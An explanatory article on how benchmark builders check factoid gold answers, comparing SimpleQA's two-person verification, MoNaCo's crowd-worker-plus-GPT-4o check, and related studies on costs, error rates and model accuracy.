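# Checking benchmark answers with crowd workers and a language model, and when the result can be trusted

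## Factoid questions, gold answers and why they are checked twice

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with stored answers that developers use to compare language models. Many benchmarks consist of factoid questions, which are short questions of fact with one correct answer, such as a name, a date, a number, or yes or no. The term is older than language models. The US standards institute NIST began running a competition for question-answering systems in 1999, and Voorhees and Dang, in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, define a factoid question as a "fact-based, short answer question", such as "How many calories are there in ..." They contrast it with a list question, such as a request for the names of chewing gums, for which a system has to collect its answer from several documents.

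A gold answer is the answer a benchmark stores as correct. A grader, now usually another language model, compares each answer from the model under test with the gold answer and gives a point if the two agree. Nobody looks the fact up again at that stage, so errors in the gold answers make the score less accurate. Gold answers usually come from workers, paid crowd annotators who look up each question and write down what they find. Workers sometimes misread pages or answer in haste, so careful benchmark builders get a second opinion on every answer. For a long time that meant paying another person, but some builders now use a checking model, a language model that answers the same question so that the builder can compare its answer with the worker's.

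### What a wrong gold answer costs

WebQSP, a widely used set of questions collected through Google's search suggestions, contains the question "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* that its gold answer is the year 2005. A model that names Murray's home town of Dunblane gets no point, so its leaderboard score is the same as if it had not known the answer.

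In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers to physics problems. The study separates three causes of an apparent mistake. In a model error, the question and reference answer are sound, and the model answers incorrectly. In a grader error, the grader marks a correct answer wrong, often because it is in a different form from the reference answer. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is defective. Only model errors should count against the model, but a raw score counts all three as mistakes.

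Wrong gold answers also limit the score a model can get. If a share *e* of the gold answers is wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores 1 − *e*, or 97% when *e* is 3%. A model with true accuracy *a* scores roughly *a*(1 − *e*), assuming that the faulty questions are about as hard for it as the rest and that it never repeats a wrong gold answer. The loss matters most for very strong models. When *e* is 3%, a model with 99% true accuracy scores about 96%, and about three of its four points of apparent error come from the benchmark. A model with 40% true accuracy scores 38.8%, so the loss hardly matters.

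Wrong labels affect rankings sooner than that. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that when the leading systems score within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels "start deciding the order". Its task is different, picking the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, but the same point applies here.

An error rate of a few percent would be good for many older datasets. Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs by hand from 16 datasets built on databases of linked facts, and judged only 57% correct on average and 52% correct for WebQSP. The percentages for individual datasets are rough, because most samples held just 60 questions and badly posed questions counted against a dataset along with wrong answers, but a score on a dataset with so many flawed pairs is still close to meaningless.

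### Two trainers for every SimpleQA question

The best-documented attempt to have people check gold answers properly is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factoid questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI's annotators, whom the company calls AI trainers, built the set.

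One trainer wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. Each question had to have only one correct answer. For example, a trainer could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the question had to specify "which city" or "which company". ChatGPT-based filters checked for rule violations, such as missing units or answers that would change over time, and trainers revised the questions that broke the rules.

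Another trainer then answered the question "without seeing the original response", according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). The second trainer therefore couldn't simply accept the first answer, and a mistake would survive only if both trainers made it independently. The second trainer also judged whether the question had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer confirmed both points, and the trainers' sources included at least two different websites.

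Two human trainers supplied the answers, but a ChatGPT classifier determined whether they agreed.

### The audit of 1,000 questions

Once the set was final, Wei and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random and had a third trainer answer them. A ChatGPT grader compared the trainer's answers with the gold answers and marked 56 of the trainer's answers incorrect. The researchers then reviewed all 56 by hand.

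| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third trainer answered incompletely, e.g. gave a year where the question asked for month and year | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source, e.g. by misreading it | 6 |
| The question or its gold answer had a real fault | 28 |

Twenty-eight faulty questions in a sample of 1,000 is 2.8%, so Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 3% for the whole benchmark. At 2.8%, about 120 of its 4,326 questions would be faulty. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. Half of the mismatches had nothing to do with the gold answers, so a builder who took the raw disagreement rate of 5.6% as the error rate would have doubled the estimate.

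The figure could also be too low, because the researchers read only the mismatches. If all three trainers took the same wrong date from the same page, their answers agreed and nobody inspected the question. This is plausible because Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, although the rule about two websites gives some protection. Wei and colleagues also say that their estimate holds only if the grader never accepted an answer that was in fact different. However, a "fault" here often means a question with two defensible answers, one of which is the gold answer, so the share of gold answers that are flatly false is presumably smaller than 2.8%.

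Later work suggests that agreement between two people is a weaker guarantee than SimpleQA's 3% implies. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, built a Korean counterpart from 1,501 questions, with annotators from two crowdsourcing platforms checking each other's work. That check removed 338 questions. Researchers then reviewed the 1,164 reported as remaining and removed another 226, or 19%, for problems such as ambiguity, answers that depend on the date, and typing errors. SimpleQA's figure is probably lower partly because its automatic filters and the extra questions it put to the second trainer target these problems.

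Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rechecked SimpleQA in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first cut the set to 1,218 questions, preferring those that leading models got wrong, which tends to select faulty questions as well as hard ones. They then dropped 101 that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, and corrected others where they could. They dropped another 44 because the sources gave numbers too far apart. Over these two steps, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 56.5, with no change to the model. It reached 58.4 when the researchers added an acceptable range to numeric gold answers. The cleaned version is still in use, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists new runs from August 2026 on its *SimpleQA Verified* page.

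### Kinds of faulty question

The gold answer to the Andy Murray question is wrong. A second opinion works best on this kind of error, because anyone who reads the question properly will answer with a place.

Other faults are in the question itself. SimpleQA's audit found **ambiguous questions** about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying distance. Zhang and colleagues give a clearer example from WebQSP, "What does George Wilson do for a living?", which could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the *Dennis the Menace* comic strip, or any of several athletes. A second person reveals the ambiguity only if they happen to read the question differently. If both people think of *Gatsby*, their answers agree and the question stays in.

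Whether workers notice **conflicting sources** depends on where they look. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, but two workers who both start from Wikipedia will not discover this.

Some questions have more than one right answer, although the writer knew of only one. John Lennon's Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question that asks for the year has two right answers. A model that gives both years may even score worse than a model that gives one. SimpleQA's grading rules treat an answer as incorrect if it adds a wrong name to the right one, and a grader who has only one year to check against could easily treat the extra year the same way. Questions like this also make the ceiling described earlier less strict, since a perfect model will sometimes give the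 stored answer by luck.

A second opinion doesn't help with **answers that change over time**, because both people are right on the day they answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 benchmark that has China as the gold answer for the world's most populous country, which is now India. The paper compares the gold answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with the results of a web search in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of those gold answers were out of date. On 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, a benchmark from 2019, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong. These percentages carry some error because the search was automatic, and human reviewers found that about one in ten of its answers did not fit the evidence it had retrieved.

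Benchmark builders handle questions whose answers change over time in two ways. One is to exclude them, as SimpleQA tried to do. Its trainers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, only who it is in season 13, and they could not simply add "as of 2023" to a question whose answer might change. The other is to accept that answers will change and record when they were true. *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,315 questions that each take a lot of research to answer, stores the date of every answer and labels each question by how often its answer is likely to change. Only about half of the questions have answers that are expected to stay the same.

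### Why builders replace the second person

MoNaCo also shows how much work it takes to have a second person check the answers. One of its questions asks whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. To answer it, someone has to find every party's leader and then each leader's gender. Splitting the 1,315 questions this way produced 90,773 smaller ones. Of these, 82,224 were factoid questions, including 40,125 yes-or-no questions.

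Wolfson and colleagues paid workers $0.20 for each factoid answer. A single pass over the factoid questions therefore costs about $16,400 in pay, and having a second worker answer every question would double that. A full second pass would also have added roughly 8,000 look-ups for each of the ten workers who did all the answering. The researchers say they wanted to reduce annotation costs, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each question and called in a second worker only for disputed questions, where the first worker and the model gave different answers.

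The saving comes from not rechecking the questions on which the worker and the model agree. That makes the remaining error rate, the share of gold answers still wrong after checking, harder to guess than it is for two people. A worker and a model can make the same mistake just as two trainers can, for example when the worker reads the web page from which the model learned the wrong date. The shared error then counts as a confirmed answer. How often this happens depends on how good the worker and the model are and how much their mistakes overlap.

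It also matters which models the surviving errors favour. When two people leave a wrong gold answer in place, every model that answers correctly loses a point, and there is no particular reason for the error to help one developer's model over another's. But if a wrong gold answer got through because GPT-4o gave it too, GPT-4o stands to gain a point for its own mistake when it later takes the test. Other models trained on similar data may gain one too, while a model that answers correctly loses one.

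## Running the check with one worker and one model

Wolfson and colleagues hired MoNaCo's workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Candidates needed more than 5,000 completed jobs and an approval rating above 95%, and the researchers kept those who did best in a trial round. Each factoid question then went through these steps:

1. A worker looks up the answer in the English Wikipedia and records the evidence, which means the page, the section, and the sentence or table column containing the answer. The worker also sees the long question that the short one came from, in case the short one is ambiguous on its own.
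2. GPT-4o, the checking model, answers the same question separately.
3. A different prompt gives GPT-4o the question and both answers and asks whether the answers are the same. Here GPT-4o acts as the matcher, the program or model that decides whether two differently worded answers agree.
4. If the matcher replies "yes", the worker's answer becomes the gold answer.
5. If the matcher replies "no", the question is disputed and goes to another worker. This continues until two answers agree.

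### A match and a dispute

For example, the question might be what year *The Glass Ferry*, an invented film, came out. The worker opens the film's Wikipedia page, writes "1974" and marks the opening sentence as evidence. GPT-4o writes a line of reasoning and then "1974". The matcher outputs "yes". To get this checked answer, the builder pays one worker $0.20 and makes two calls to GPT-4o.

The next question is who composed the film's music. The page lists the crew in a table, and the worker copies the editor's name from the row above the composer's. This is a realistic slip, since 68% of MoNaCo's evidence comes from tables. GPT-4o gives the composer's name, and the matcher returns "no". A second worker then reads the correct row and gives the same name as GPT-4o.

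The paper says the process continued until two answers agreed, but not whether GPT-4o's answer can still be one of the two. If it can, the second worker's agreement with GPT-4o settles the question. If only workers' answers count, each name has one vote and a third worker has to answer. An appendix describes the second worker as validating the answer in GPT-4o's place, which fits the workers-only rule better but doesn't explain what happens when the two workers disagree. Anyone copying the procedure has to choose a rule and write it down, because the choice affects both the cost and the errors that remain.

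### Choices hidden in the prompts

GPT-4o works closed-book, answering from what it learned in training, without search or documents. Because the worker reads a page and the model doesn't, the model is unlikely to repeat a worker's misreading of a table row. But it will often be wrong about obscure facts, and each time it is, a worker's correct answer goes to a second person.

The prompt also tells GPT-4o to answer every question, even if its information is out of date, so the model has to guess when it lacks the information. A guessed name or date will rarely match the worker's, so the only harm is an extra look-up. A guess at a yes-or-no question will match about half the time, and the check then confirms an answer it hasn't really tested. Nearly half of MoNaCo's factoid questions are yes-or-no questions.

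A builder could let the model say "I don't know" instead. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models this way on its own benchmark of factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, working without documents, declined to answer 53% of the questions and got 13.5% wrong. If refusals counted as disputes along with the wrong answers, a builder with questions that hard would have to send about two thirds of them to a second worker. That would remove most of the saving, but the remaining agreements would be better evidence.

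The matching prompt tells GPT-4o to accept different names for the same person or country, which is clearly right. It also tells GPT-4o to treat numbers that are "very close to each other" as similar, without giving a margin. That is sensible for populations but risky for years, since 1974 and 1975 are very close numbers but different answers. The prompt that Wolfson and colleagues later used to score models on the finished benchmark does give a margin, of 1 to 5.5 percentage points.

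One example in the matching prompt is, if anything, too strict. The question is how long Fahd was king of Saudi Arabia, and the two answers to compare are "23 years" and "13 June 1982 – 1 August 2005". The prompt gives "no" as the correct verdict, although the dates span 23 years. A false "no" like this costs $0.20, but a false "yes" can put a wrong answer into the benchmark.

### Lists and unanswerable questions

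The researchers did not use GPT-4o to check the 8,549 list questions, saying that such questions are still hard for models. Their own test supported this, with GPT-4o finding an average of 62% of the items in the gold lists and only 28% on lists of 101 to 500 items. A check against GPT-4o would have left most of the long lists disputed, so the researchers paid two workers $0.50 each to answer every list question.

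Two workers rarely produce identical lists, so Wolfson and colleagues set two thresholds. The overlap, or the number of shared items divided by the length of the longer list, had to be above 0.77. The difference in length, divided by the same number, had to be below 0.25. Suppose one worker lists ten vegan dishes and another lists nine, with eight in common. The overlap is 0.8 and the length difference is 0.1, so the lists pass and the eight shared dishes become the gold answer. The other three dishes are dropped even if they are correct. If a pair failed either test, the question went to another worker until two lists passed both.

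An item counts as shared if all its words appear in a single item on the other list. "Paris" therefore matches "Paris, France", but "Paris, France" doesn't match "Paris", so the researchers calculate the overlap in both directions and use the higher figure. The length test matters only when several short items match one long item, as "Chile" and "Peru" would both match "Chile and Peru". When items match one to one, an overlap above 0.77 already means that the shorter list is more than 77% as long as the longer one.

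Workers could also label a question unanswerable from Wikipedia, with a short justification. GPT-4o could not help check this label because its prompt did not allow it to decline to answer. Workers used the label 5,363 times. The researchers accepted 2,965 of these labels based on the justification and sent the other 2,398 questions, where it was weak or missing, to a second worker. Afterwards, 4,083 questions (4.5% of the data) were still labeled unanswerable, so the second workers had found answers to 1,280 questions, more than half of those they received. This suggests that workers who gave a weak justification or none had often given up too early.

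### What the check saves

A full second pass costs $16,400. How much of that the hybrid check saves depends on the number of disputed questions, which Wolfson and colleagues do not report. The table assumes that one extra worker settles each dispute.

| Share disputed (assumed) | Questions sent to a second worker | Cost | Saving against a full second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,100 | $800 | $15,600 |
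| 10% | 8,200 | $1,600 | $14,800 |
| 20% | 16,400 | $3,300 | $13,200 |
| 40% | 32,900 | $6,600 | $9,900 |

The model is cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares ways of labelling hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. At the GPT-5.2 price, two calls for each of MoNaCo's factoid questions would cost roughly $160. Long prompts and written reasoning could multiply this several times, but the total would still be small.

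*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a model as second checker on questions about Indian financial regulation, and the model agreed with the human annotator on 90.7% of the sampled items. If MoNaCo had the same 9.3% dispute rate, the extra look-ups would cost about $1,500. MoNaCo's rate could well be higher, because its questions come without a passage and GPT-4o had to rely on memory.

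At a 20% dispute rate, the check would save about 30% of MoNaCo's total annotation bill. With a full second pass, that bill would be roughly $44,000 at the published rates: $32,900 for two rounds of factoid answers, $8,500 for lists, and $2,600 for writing the long questions and splitting them up.

For a small benchmark with cheap look-ups, the hybrid check hardly saves enough money to justify the extra work. A second worker for SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would cost about $870 at MoNaCo's rate, and the hybrid check would save less than $700 of that at a 20% dispute rate. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates that sharing the work with models saves 70% of human labour costs on a large collection, but that the 20 to 25 hours of expert set-up may not be worthwhile below 1,000 lines. MoNaCo's check needs less preparation, since it consists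 of two prompts and some bookkeeping.

Pay per answer can understate the cost of a usable answer. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, at a cost of $40.98 per 100 examples. Discarding the answers of unreliable workers, who still had to be paid, raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. If poor vetting has the same effect on a factoid benchmark, each avoided look-up saves more than its list price, but the first answers, on which the whole check depends, are also worse.

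### The missing error rate

Wolfson and colleagues also do not report how many of the answers that passed the check were wrong. They did review 2,079 of the smaller question-answering tasks, about 2% of the total, to give workers feedback, and they validated the final answer to each of the 1,315 long questions by hand.

Neither review gives an error rate for the factoid answers. The feedback reviews could have produced one if the researchers had drawn the tasks at random, recorded the errors and kept answers accepted by GPT-4o separate from the rest, but the paper reports no such count. Checking the final answers helps catch large mistakes but is less effective against small ones, because half of the long questions depend on more than 23 smaller ones, and some on hundreds. If the gender of one party leader is wrong, the share of women among left-wing leaders changes by a fraction of a percentage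 point, and the result looks just as plausible.

### Other ways to divide the work

Other benchmark builders use models but still have people look at every answer.

CRAG is the clearest example of how disagreement with a model, even a weak one, can expose errors that careful human review misses. Annotators reviewed each answer drawn from the web twice, a third, more experienced auditor settled conflicts, and engineers checked the answers drawn from databases. Yang and colleagues also compared the gold answers with the output of simple question-answering systems and asked the auditors to look again wherever the two differed. The ordinary answer review had corrected 5% of the answers, and these extra checks changed another 2%, or about 90 of the 4,409. Most of the disagreements must have been model errors, so the method is inefficient, but a mistaken disagreement can't make the benchmark worse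 in the way that a mistaken agreement can. For a builder who can afford full human review, flagging answers for another look is probably the best use of a model.

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used models at an earlier stage. Its multiple-choice questions have several correct options, and many come from older datasets with unreliable labels. At least two annotators judged each of 1,650 questions. They could see the original answer and four anonymous model answers, but were instructed to solve the question themselves first. If they disagreed, a third annotator reviewed the same material and both decisions, then either chose the final answer or discarded the question. The researchers removed 47 questions because of ambiguity or disagreement.

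This is far more expensive than MoNaCo's check. The annotators earned at least $35 an hour and were told to spend at least five minutes on each question, so two of them cost nearly $6 per question, against $0.20 for a MoNaCo look-up. The questions cover legal documents and biomedical articles, which partly explains the difference. The design also lets annotators copy a model's answer, regardless of their instructions. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for extracting information from historical documents, reduces this risk by showing people two conflicting outputs, so there is no single suggestion to accept.

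A model can also review the evidence instead of answering the question itself. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated company records, models check whether the cited evidence is enough to derive the reference answer. Three people reviewed 50 items that the models had accepted and 50 that they had rejected, without knowing which were which. Nobody objected to any of the accepted items, while at least one person objected to 29 of the rejected ones. The other 21 were apparently fine, so the models rejected more than they needed to, which wastes items but does no harm to those that remain. Because only 50 accepted items were reviewed, finding no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. This kind of review would suit factoid questions for which workers have already recorded a page and a sentence, as they did for MoNaCo.

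Disputed questions can be settled with more answers or discarded. MoNaCo collects more answers until two agree. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, used only people and discarded disputed questions. Two additional annotators answered each question from the source text, then saw the original answer and said whether they still preferred their own. If either did, the question was removed. Discarding removes ambiguous questions that a third worker might settle by luck, but it also removes hard questions that one annotator got wrong. MoNaCo could not easily discard disputed questions, because a single missing answer can leave a long question without a result.

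At the other extreme, people see only the items the model is unsure about. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides items by uncertainty among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It sets the two uncertainty thresholds so that the share of wrong labels stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In the paper's experiments, this cut labelling costs by 79%. The guarantee is an advantage over MoNaCo's check, which has nothing like it. But many of the labels come from a model alone, which is awkward for a benchmark that will later be used to score models.

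### Weighting the workers

All these schemes treat every worker's answer as equally good. With several answers per question, a builder can estimate which workers are reliable and give them more weight. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* does this with AQER, a method for short answers to questions with one correct answer. AQER turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the vectors for each question. It then gives more weight to workers whose answers are usually close to the average, recalculates the averages with those weights, and repeats until the weights settle.

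Averaging works because independent mistakes point in different directions and partly cancel out. If *S* is the typical similarity between a worker's answer and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the average of *M* workers' answers has a similarity to the truth of about

*S* / √(*S*² + (1 − *S*²)/*M*).

For *S* = 0.6, this gives 0.86 with five workers and 0.96 with twenty. The calculation fails if many workers make the same mistake, although the weights give some protection as long as the better workers answer correctly. In two tests, each with 40 workers answering 15 questions about Wikipedia texts, AQER's ratings of the workers correlated with experts' grades at 0.95 and 0.92.

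AQER weights only the workers' answers, then scores a language model by comparing its answers with the weighted average. The model therefore can't influence the answers used to grade it. AQER suggests evaluating people and models jointly but leaves that for future work. Using only workers is also expensive. Five workers at MoNaCo's rate cost $1 per question, while the hybrid check costs about $0.24 at a 20% dispute rate. A cheaper use of the same idea would be to have all workers answer a small common set of questions, find the weak workers, and run the hybrid check with the rest.

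### How accurate workers and models are, alone and together

The most careful comparison of crowd workers with a language model is already old. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 415 Mechanical Turk workers sorted 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "background" and "method". Earlier studies had often compared models with badly managed crowds, so the researchers vetted workers, removed poor ones between batches, and collected 20 labels per piece with each of two interfaces. The best of the eight ways they tried of combining the labels reached 81.5% accuracy, against 83.6% for GPT-4 alone.

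Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' labels raised accuracy to 87.5% with the best method, because workers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other four categories. This is encouraging for a hybrid check, which also depends on people and models making different mistakes. But only two of the eight methods beat GPT-4 alone, and they used up to 20 workers' labels, whereas MoNaCo's check usually has one.

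Newer evidence also favours models over crowds. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed with human coders about as closely as the coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the coders consistently less. But all of this work involves judging a text that is provided. It doesn't measure the advantage a worker has over a closed-book model when the worker can look up a date in Wikipedia, so it can't show which is more likely to be right about a factoid question.

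High agreement between a person and a model can also be weak evidence that they are right. For *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), one of the authors and Anthropic's Claude separately reviewed 251 candidate test queries and agreed on whether to keep 250 of them. Yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.665 out of a maximum of 1, because both reviewers kept almost every query and would have agreed on nearly 99% of them by chance. They agreed on all the labels for the queries they kept, but a machine had suggested labels for every candidate before the review, and two reviewers who both accept a plausible suggestion will agree whether or not it is right. MoNaCo avoids this problem because GPT-4o and the worker each start with only the question.

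In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), replacing human validators with a model made grammar tests measurably easier for other models. Each test item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the model being tested has to prefer the correct one. Human validators reject some pairs because they disagree with the test's author about which sentence is correct. A model is more likely to agree with the author, so it leaves those pairs in.

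## Deciding whether the model knows the answers

The hybrid check becomes expensive if the checking model is often wrong, and unreliable if the model guesses at yes-or-no questions. Wolfson and colleagues do not report GPT-4o's accuracy on their own factoid questions. They justify relying on it by citing two sources for the "near human performance of LLMs on factoid QA tasks".

### The evidence for "near human"

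*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on questions from two older benchmarks: Natural Questions, which reflects what people look up, and TriviaQA, which comes from quiz websites. The researchers ran the tests in April 2023 and graded the answers themselves. GPT-4 got 78.8% right on Natural Questions and 90.2% on TriviaQA. Bing Chat, which could search the web, did about equally well, with 79.9% and 89.6%.

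Those are good scores, but they don't show that GPT-4 was near human performance. The human figures in the paper measure how often a second person agreed with the first about whether a model's answer was correct, not how well people answer the questions.

Wang and colleagues also dropped questions whose answers change over time and some whose gold answers were plainly wrong. This removed 590 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 62 of 2,000 from TriviaQA. MoNaCo kept questions with changing answers, and about one in six of its long questions has an answer likely to change every year.

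The other source is "OpenAI, 2024", which fits two entries in MoNaCo's bibliography, the GPT-4 technical report and the system card for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Elsewhere in the paper, the same citation follows a mention of reasoning models, so there it must mean o1. Here it could mean either, so it's unclear which result Wolfson and colleagues had in mind. They used GPT-4o for the checking, not GPT-4 or o1.

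SimpleQA does allow a comparison with people. The third trainer in its audit scored 94.4%, while Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. The trainer could look things up and GPT-4o could not. That makes this the right comparison for the hybrid check, where MoNaCo's workers had Wikipedia open and GPT-4o did not, though it would be unfair as a test of memory.

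### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, yet its score of 38.2% is about half of what GPT-4 got on Natural Questions. Both figures are correct, and the gap comes mostly from how the benchmark builders chose their questions.

SimpleQA's trainers saw four model answers to every question they wrote and could keep the question only if at least one of the four was wrong. For most of the project, all four came from versions of GPT-4. Suppose a model always answers 800 out of 1,000 questions correctly and gets the other 200 right half the time. Its accuracy is 90%. If a builder keeps only the questions on which at least one of four attempts fails, all 800 easy questions are removed and about 188 of the others remain, on which the same model scores 50%.

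Software generated many of MoNaCo's factoid questions from earlier answers. For example, once a worker has listed the parties in a country, the software generates a question about who leads each one. The parties include both famous and tiny ones, so the set is probably harder than Natural Questions and easier than SimpleQA. That still leaves a range of about 40 percentage points for the model's accuracy.

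The yes-or-no questions, nearly half of the total, make accuracy harder to interpret. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest by tossing a coin, its accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

A model that can answer 38% of yes-or-no questions without guessing would score 69%, because about half of its guesses on the rest would be right. A model that can answer 79% would score 89%. Guessing therefore narrows the gap between the two models from 41 points to 20.

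Accuracy can be even more misleading when most questions have the same answer. If a benchmark builder asks whether each politician on a long list ever served as prime minister, the answer is nearly always no, so a model that always says "no" will look very accurate.

### Newer models

Wei and colleagues already considered Natural Questions and TriviaQA too easy for the models of 2024. SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned version of SimpleQA, says more about recent progress. Haas and colleagues published these closed-book results in 2025:

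| Model | Correct, of all questions | Attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 99.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 97.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 33.9% | 36.9% |

So a builder who replaced GPT-4o with the best model of 2025 would have gained about 20 points on obscure questions and still had a checker that was wrong on almost half of them. Those models are now several generations old. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. Either should be a far better checker than GPT-4o, but a builder can't tell from a ranking how many of their own questions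 the model can answer.

Search makes a much bigger difference than a newer model. Haas and colleagues report "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search. They cleaned the benchmark partly with models that had search, which probably raised those scores a little. But most of the gain must be real, since the same models scored at most 55% without search.

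Scores on SimpleQA Verified also depend on the prompt. In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models to treat the test as a guessing game and give their single best guess. It retired its earlier scores because some models had declined most of the questions and others almost none. Anyone who quotes a score as evidence that a model knows enough should check which prompt produced it.

A high score can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every group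 at least once in four tries, so they were able to do the tasks but didn't do them reliably.

These aren't factoid questions, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, so the percentages don't apply to questions about names and dates. The inconsistency is still relevant to MoNaCo's check, which compares one answer from GPT-4o with one from a worker. If a model that usually answers a question correctly gets it wrong this time, the worker's correct answer goes to a second worker, which costs $0.20. A single correct answer from the model is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, which matters if the builder wants to trust the model on similar questions.

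### Where accuracy falls

**Obscure subjects** are the main difficulty. One question in SimpleQA Verified is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017-18 season. Few web pages contain this fact, so it will appear rarely, if at all, in a model's training data. Models' knowledge also varies by region. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of 9,045 questions with lists as answers, found that models did best on North and South American subjects and worst on African and Asian ones. A builder whose questions cover the whole world should not judge a model by how well it knows American films.

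**Exact dates and numbers** are difficult because a model can know roughly the right answer and still be wrong. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. A model that remembers only the year must still choose among hundreds of days. When Haas and colleagues asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model answered 2,111,532, but the gold answer was 2,111,578. SimpleQA's trainers had to find questions that a model got wrong, and 33% of the answers in the benchmark are dates and another 15% are numbers. Those shares are consistent with such questions being difficult, though they may also partly reflect how easy the questions are to write.

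**Recent facts** are a problem for any closed-book model, because it learns nothing after its training data ends. SimpleQA avoids this by asking only about things that people could look up by the end of 2023. MoNaCo's workers read Wikipedia as it was on the day they answered, so if a party had changed its leader since GPT-4o's training, the worker would give the new name and GPT-4o the old one. Facts from shortly before the cutoff are also risky, because they have had less time to spread across the web. In ListQA, which concentrates on 2017 to 2024, every model did better on timeless questions than on questions restricted to a period.

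**Lists** are hard because the model has to recall every item. Wolfson and colleagues gave all of MoNaCo's list questions to GPT-4o and measured precision, the share of its items that were on the gold list, and recall, the share of the gold list that it found:

| Items on the gold list | Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 4,812 | 68.9% | 61.1% |
| 6–10 | 1,312 | 72.8% | 65.6% |
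| 11–20 | 1,064 | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 21–100 | 1,206 | 80.1% | 53.5% |
| 101–500 | 137 | 79.8% | 27.6% |
| More than 500 | 18 | 80.8% | 2.5% |

For a question with 200 correct items, GPT-4o would list about 70 items and get 55 right, based on its average rates for lists of 101 to 500 items. It stops after listing the well-known ones. These figures are approximate because the researchers matched items by shared words and could have missed a correct item listed under another name.

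The model can't be relied on for short lists either. GPT-4o found only 61% of the items on lists of two to five. MoNaCo's check required two workers' lists to overlap by more than 77%, so GPT-4o's typical list would have failed when compared with a perfect worker's.

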